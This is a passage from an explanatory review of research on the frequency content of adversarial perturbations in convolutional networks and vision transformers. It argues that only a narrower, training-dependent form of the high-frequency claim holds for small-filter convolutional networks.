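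In *Season*, Wang, Gao and Xu (August 2026) reported that the ratio of high- to low-frequency energy in ImageNet gradients was 1.75 for a ResNet-50 and 0.88 for a ViT-B/16. The two models clearly differ, but a ratio above 1 does not necessarily mean a high-frequency bias. If the researchers separated the frequencies with the same blur they used in their attack, white noise, which has no frequency bias, would have a ratio of about 9, so both models' gradients would be biased towards low frequencies.

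Two results point the other way. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports that DeepFool perturbations on 1,000 ImageNet images spread over almost the whole spectrum for a ViT-B/16, but less widely for a ResNet-50 and another convolutional network. Krishnamachari and colleagues also found an ImageNet transformer sensitive to middle and high frequencies. Differences in attacks and training may explain some of the disagreement. High-frequency attacks can fool transformers. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, they worked about as well as low-frequency ones on Qwen3-VL-2B, which processes images with a transformer.

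### A narrower claim

A weaker form of the high-frequency claim does hold for convolutional networks with small filters. With standard training, their perturbations tend to be higher-frequency than those of other architectures trained on the same images, provided that fine detail helps with the task. The evidence is strongest for CIFAR-10 and weaker for ImageNet, where the models usually differ in more than their architecture.

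Even for these networks, "inherently" is the wrong word, because training can change the spectrum without changing the filters. Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, found that weight decay reduced the build-up of high-frequency energy in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 more than threefold. Adversarial training makes convolutional networks vulnerable mainly at low frequencies. The narrower claim also describes only the perturbations that attacks usually find, and attacks can succeed without high frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues don't claim that all perturbations are purely high-frequency, and Guo and colleagues fooled a ResNet-50, a standard small-filter network, on every image using only low frequencies.
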